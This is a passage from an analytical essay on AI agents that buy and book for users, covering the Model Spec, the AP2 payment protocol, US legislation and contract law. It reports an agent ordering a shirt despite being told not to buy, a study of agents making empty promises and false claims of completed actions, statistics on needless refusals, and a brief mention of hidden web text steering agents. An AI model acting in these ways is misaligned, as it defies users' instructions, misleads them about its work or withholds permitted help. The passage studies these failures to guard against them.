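Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the Spec that criticises purely literal obedience, but also any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If the model expects a user might regret a request, it can raise the point and help him reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made. If a request is ambiguous, the model should satisfy every reading where possible and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. The €380 room satisfies both readings of the budget, which is a further reason to prefer it.

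In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would end up judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This reason for restraint also applies to small purchases, because an agent that swaps a user's hotel for a more sensible one replaces the user's idea of a good trip with the provider's.

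Suppose a user on a diet tells his agent to order crisps. The agent may be 80 per cent sure that he will regret it, and it may be right. But his request is clear, so this isn't a problem of interpretation, and the formula can't settle whether his present wish or his later regret should count. Under § 8.09 of the *Restatement*, a human agent has to follow all lawful instructions. The AI agent can remind him of the diet, preferably once, and should then order the crisps.

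The Spec doesn't make a model loyal to its user alone. Newsroom America explains that developers direct applications within boundaries set by OpenAI, and that users direct the model's work within those constraints. For example, a travel site could tell its agent to show partner hotels first. The Spec's other rules may require disclosure, but a user who wants undivided loyalty still needs to consider who built the application as well as the model.

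OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A better test is a user who types May when booking a room for a trade fair in March. The instruction is clear but probably wrong. A human agent who knew that he meant March could book March under § 2.02, but an AI agent can only think it likely. If it is 95 per cent sure and the room is non-refundable, the expected loss from silently correcting him is €19, more than the €5 cost of asking, so it should ask. If he doesn't answer and rooms are running out, it can reserve one for each month at a rate with free cancellation and tell him.

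## How should an agent show and record what it may commit to?

Even if an agent understands its user perfectly, the companies it deals with never see the user's instruction. A shop needs to know whether it can rely on the agent's order, and everyone involved needs evidence if they later disagree about what the user allowed.

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an invented case in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it. When the user challenges the charge, the retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the provider can show that the user said not to buy, and the payment service can show the payment. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the payment to the task.

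The retailer accepted the order because the user had let the agent into his shop account, perhaps weeks earlier. The retailer's system received a valid access token, a piece of data that lets an application use an account. The ban on buying never left the provider. Luitel sets five requirements for a chain of evidence that would close this gap:

1. A verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent at that time and the task.
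2. Limits for that task, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase".
3. A reference that connects the records of all the companies involved.
4. A check against the limits before each action.
5. Records that reveal any later change.

He suggests connecting the records with a random task number that every company stores, like the identifiers engineers use to follow one request through several systems. The number should be short-lived and contain no name, because companies could otherwise use it to track people.

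The check before each action would help the user most, since it would have stopped the order at the checkout. The other requirements mainly produce proof, which may not be enough. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, American law on electronic transfers presumes that a consumer authorised a payment if he gave an agent the credentials for it, even if the agent went beyond what he intended. If the shirt buyer paid from his bank account, he could lose against his bank even after proving that he had forbidden the purchase. He would have a much better case against the provider, whose own records contain the instruction.

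### The Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for payments by agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is now developing it further. AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed the file and whether it has changed since.

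Early AP2 documentation described three kinds of mandate, including an "intent mandate" for purchases made while the user is absent. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one exact purchase.

| Mandate | Who signs | What it contains | Who checks it |
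|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | User | Acceptable items and merchants | Merchant |
| Closed checkout | User if present, otherwise the agent | One exact order, which the merchant has signed | Merchant |
| Open payment | User | Limits on amount, payee, card and payment date | Card or wallet company, card network, merchant's payment processor |
| Closed payment | User if present, otherwise the agent | Exact amount, payee and card | The same companies |

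If the user is at the screen, he approves the exact order, so only the closed mandates are necessary. If he has left, the Frankfurt booking would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates and includes its own public key, so that no other program can use them.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the drafts to the user. He approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them with his key.
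3. The agent finds a room. The hotel sends a signed file with the room and the price.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for this offer and signs them with its own key. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the hotel's file, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the amount and the payee against his limits and issues a payment token.
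6. The hotel checks the order against its own file and against the limits in the open checkout mandate. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The processor and the hotel send back signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds that a merchant who isn't sure it can meet the request may ask the user to come back and confirm. It also treats every language model as a potential attacker, because it assumes nobody can reliably prevent hidden text on a web page from steering an agent. The checks therefore run in ordinary code. A hotel that deceives the agent could still get a €400 booking, but the checks would block one for €4,000.

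### What the signatures leave open

Only the €400 in the user's instruction fits easily into an AP2 mandate. The standard limits do not cover the town or the nights of a stay, and the date limit applies to the day of payment. The agent could list acceptable rooms by product number, but it would have to choose them first, and it might choose rooms in Frankfurt (Oder). Companies can add new kinds of limit if they define how software should check them, so "convenient for the fair" would have to be restated as something measurable, such as "within five kilometres of the fairground".

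The agent also drafts the mandates, and the specification doesn't define how the agent works out what the user wants. If it confuses the two towns then, the user may sign a mandate for the wrong one, and every later check will pass despite the mistake. Wagman argues more generally that a signature can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent interpreted his preferences correctly or acted in his interest. He therefore wants mandates to record the user's priorities, the trade-offs he accepts, and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have stopped the Frankfurt booking even though the agent had the town wrong, so it is more useful than a longer description of the trip.

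AP2 also lets a trusted provider sign with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval. That may be enough for a hotel, but in a dispute between the user and the provider, the provider would be relying on its own word. The user should therefore receive a copy of the mandate as soon as they approve it.

The specification does not settle how long companies must keep the mandates, how a user can retrieve them or who bears a loss. Retention matters for travel because a guest may book in October and discover the error at the railway station in March, when a provider that deletes records after 90 days would no longer have the mandate.

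### When the user approves a restatement

For purchases in the user's absence, AP2's documentation requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy, and the user must approve this. Luitel proposes something similar. The provider keeps the original request, turns it into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and shows them to the user before the agent starts. A good restatement of the Frankfurt instruction would have four lines:

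- **Town:** Frankfurt am Main, where the trade fair takes place
- **Stay:** 10 to 12 March, two nights
- **Price:** up to €400 for the whole stay
- **Non-refundable rates:** ask first

The user can correct any item on the list in a few seconds. To write the list, the agent must also decide whether €400 is a limit per night or for the whole stay, which it might otherwise have left unclear. The provider keeps the user's original sentence, so a judge can later compare it with the list.

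The user's approval matters legally because it turns the four lines from the agent's interpretation into his own declaration. Until he approves them, the provider has to answer for a misreading. If the first line reads "Frankfurt (Oder)" and he approves it without noticing, the provider can argue that its agent booked what he ordered. A German user may still be able to avoid the contract with the hotel, but the provider may no longer have to reimburse him for the hotel's reliance loss.

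In the earlier invented example, a provider that answers for misreadings loses €3.00 per booking. If users catch 80 per cent of the errors in the restatement, the remaining loss is €0.60 per booking. If they catch only 5 per cent, it is €2.85. The user bears all of the remaining loss in both cases, so the provider has a strong reason to collect approvals and almost none to care whether users read what they approve.

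There is good evidence that people often don't read what they are shown. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) found that only one or two in 1,000 shoppers on the websites of 90 software companies opened the licence agreement. A licence runs to many pages, though, whereas a restatement has four lines about something the user wants. Browser warnings are a closer comparison, because they are short and interrupt a task. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that users clicked past 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33 per cent of Firefox's. The browsers differed in more than their warnings, but the gap suggests that attention depends heavily on how a screen works.

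A court should therefore not treat every approval alike. If the user wrote "for the trade fair" and the restatement names the wrong Frankfurt, the restatement contradicts his words, and the provider should bear the loss even though he approved it. If he wrote only "Frankfurt" and approved a line that clearly showed "(Oder)", he should bear the loss. This gives him a reason to read the list and the provider a reason to make it accurate. Providers could mark the lines that the agent inferred, since those are the ones worth checking.

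The version that computers exchange can also differ from what the user sees. AP2 defines the limit on an amount in cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A developer who followed the example to set a limit of $100.50 would set one of about one dollar instead, which would block the purchase. The opposite mistake would raise a limit a hundredfold while the screen still showed €400. The screen should therefore take its figures from the file that the user signs.

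### The AI AGENT Act

American lawmakers are considering duties for agents and their providers. Senator Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), or AI AGENT Act, as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The bill would let people use agents on large online platforms on the same terms as they use the platforms themselves. Its details appear in the June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers a month.

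The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to act for him in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Among other things, such an agent:

- must not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or benefit itself at his expense;
- must use the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- must keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request;
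- may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission.

The reference to reasonable expectations would help the Frankfurt user, as would the similar test in the European Law Institute's model rules. Providers could not remove this duty through their terms of use or any form of consent. That would probably limit what they could gain from a restatement the user approved, though his approval would still be evidence of his directions.

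Providers would have to register with the US Federal Trade Commission before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have 180 days to identify or develop standards for proving an agent's authority, revoking it and keeping auditable records. The institute's existing work on agent identity starts with agents inside organisations, so Stuff describes consumer agents that deal with outside companies as the case the institute deferred.

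Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, describes the same main duties in the bill as introduced, and notes that the bill does not settle when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss from an unauthorised purchase. Luitel adds that the bill does not expressly require different companies' records to be compatible. The shirt buyer would therefore have a right to see what his agent did, but he might be unable to match it to the retailer's records. The discussion draft also exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete. This protects the user's privacy, but a dishonest user could delete an instruction and then dispute the purchase, in which case a court should hold the deletion against him.

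The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### Disclosing the agent and its purpose

An agent should make clear that it is an AI agent and whom it is acting for. Under the German law of representation, a representative who doesn't make clear that he is acting for someone else normally becomes a party to the contract himself, which software can't do. Disclosure also affects what the other side can notice, and in many legal systems the user's right to withdraw depends on what the other side could notice.

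The most valuable disclosure is the purpose of the purchase. One line on the form would be enough: "AI agent booking for a guest who is attending the trade fair in Frankfurt am Main."

Disclosure may be mandatory for agents that telephone businesses. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, mentions that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency towards people who interact with an AI system. This presumably includes a receptionist who answers an agent's call.

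Some sellers turn agents away, so a provider that identifies its agents may be refused access more often than one that doesn't. Rida recounts that Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of an agent called Comet, in November 2025, alleging that Comet disguised automated browsing as human activity. Perplexity disputes the claims. Honest disclosure therefore needs some protection, which the AI AGENT Act would offer on large platforms by requiring fair and non-discriminatory access. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill envisages a separate point of access for agents and does not deal with agents that operate the user's browser as though they were the user.

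The purpose can be sensitive too. A hotel that learns about the trade fair may guess that the guest's employer is paying and quote him a higher price. An agent can avoid this by sending the line after the hotel has fixed the price but before the booking becomes binding.

### Showing the limits of authority

A limit usually protects the user against the hotel only if the hotel can see it, because the hotel then has no good reason to rely on an order that exceeds it. Rida explains how a merchant could check such a limit through the European Union's digital identity wallet, an official app for proving who someone is. The wallet can carry an electronic attestation such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which the merchant can verify online. According to Rida, under most European civil law, an act beyond that authority would generally not bind the user unless he had given the merchant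 other reasons to believe the act was authorized. How common such attestations become depends on European rules that are still coming into effect.

Showing a price ceiling weakens the user's bargaining position. Suppose a hotel would accept €320 and the user would pay up to €400. If the hotel doesn't know the user's ceiling, they might agree on €350. If the agent starts by presenting an attestation that it may spend up to €400, the hotel can hold out for €399, costing the user €49 more.

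AP2 reduces this problem by putting the amount limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies instead of the merchant. The hotel fixes its price in a signed file before those companies check the limit, and it learns only whether the payment succeeded. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a large booking platform that also processes payments could see its customers' limits. The rules should forbid the platform from using those limits the next time it bargains with them.

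Agents can safely show limits that don't reveal a price. A hotel that sees "No non-refundable bookings without the user's approval" learns nothing about what the guest would pay, and the limit protects him against the most expensive kind of error.

### Keeping a way out

An agent should prefer a temporary hold or a cancellable rate to a final purchase, because a contractual right to cancel does not require proof of a mistake and works in much the same way in every country. The hotel can also plan for a clear cancellation rule more easily than for a dispute about a mistake.

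But a cancellable rate is not always worth its price. Suppose the Frankfurt room costs €400 with a right to cancel and €380 without one, and the user would lose the full €380 if the agent was wrong. The extra €20 is worth paying only if the chance of an error is above 5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the user should take the cheaper rate unless his plans might change. A free one-hour hold is better, since it gives him time to check the town. Hotels would bear the cost of holds, and would probably stop offering them if agents reserved ten rooms at a time and released nine.

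A user who discovers a mistake must act without undue delay to avoid the contract. Early notice also reduces what the user owes. If a hotel learns of a mistaken booking before it has turned anyone away, its reliance loss may be zero. The agent should therefore compare each confirmation with the original instruction as soon as it arrives and alert the user to any difference. If the agent notices an error and does nothing for three weeks, the hotel may argue that the agent's knowledge counts as the user's and that it is too late to avoid the contract.

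The agent should usually ask the user before it sends the hotel a notice of avoidance, because he might want to keep the room and can't easily withdraw the notice. It can draft the message in the meantime. The main drawback is false alarms. The provider also has a conflict of interest, since promptly admitting that the agent misread the instruction creates evidence against the provider. This is a good reason to give users direct access to the record.

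### Promises that an agent can't keep

Suppose the user discovers on a Friday evening that the booking is for the wrong town and asks the agent to tell the hotel. The agent replies, "I'll write to them on Monday morning." If the software runs only when the user sends a message, nothing will happen on Monday. The user believes the agent will contact the hotel, and he may lose his right to avoid the booking while he waits.

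*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in an agent's tools or settings can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on the agent's configuration, so a developer can detect an empty one as soon as the agent makes it. The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and gave them to models in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a lasting memory or a way to pass requests to human staff.

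Four small models with downloadable weights gave 23,440 answers. When they acted as a general assistant with no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9 per cent of their answers failed; 37.2 per cent contained an empty promise and 8.7 per cent a false claim to have done something. With a scheduler, the failure rate fell to 14.8 per cent, but the models still didn't use the necessary tool for 7.6 per cent of the promises that required one.

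A much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4 per cent of cases without tools, mostly because it told users what it could not do. It also judged all the answers, including its own, so its true failure rate may be higher. The small models' failure rate depends on the requests, more than half of which came from templates the researchers wrote. On requests adapted from voice-assistant commands, the rate was 26.2 per cent. These models are weaker than the ones behind leading agents, but many businesses use small models because they are cheap.

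The researchers tried three remedies. The table shows the change in percentage points for the small models. "Needless refusals" are cases where a model declined something it could have done.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
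| Check each answer and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking the agent's answers works best, but it only keeps false statements out of them. The rewritten message no longer promises to contact the hotel on Monday, but the hotel still gets no notice. For notices with legal deadlines, the provider's software should let the agent promise a later message only after scheduling it, and should show the user the schedule entry. Sending the notice on Friday evening, as soon as the user approves it, would be even safer.

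Empty promises also matter to businesses. If a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that a colleague will call before the cancellation deadline, the guest may reasonably wait for the call. A court that applied declaration theory would go by what the guest could understand, even though the chatbot had no way to reach a colleague.
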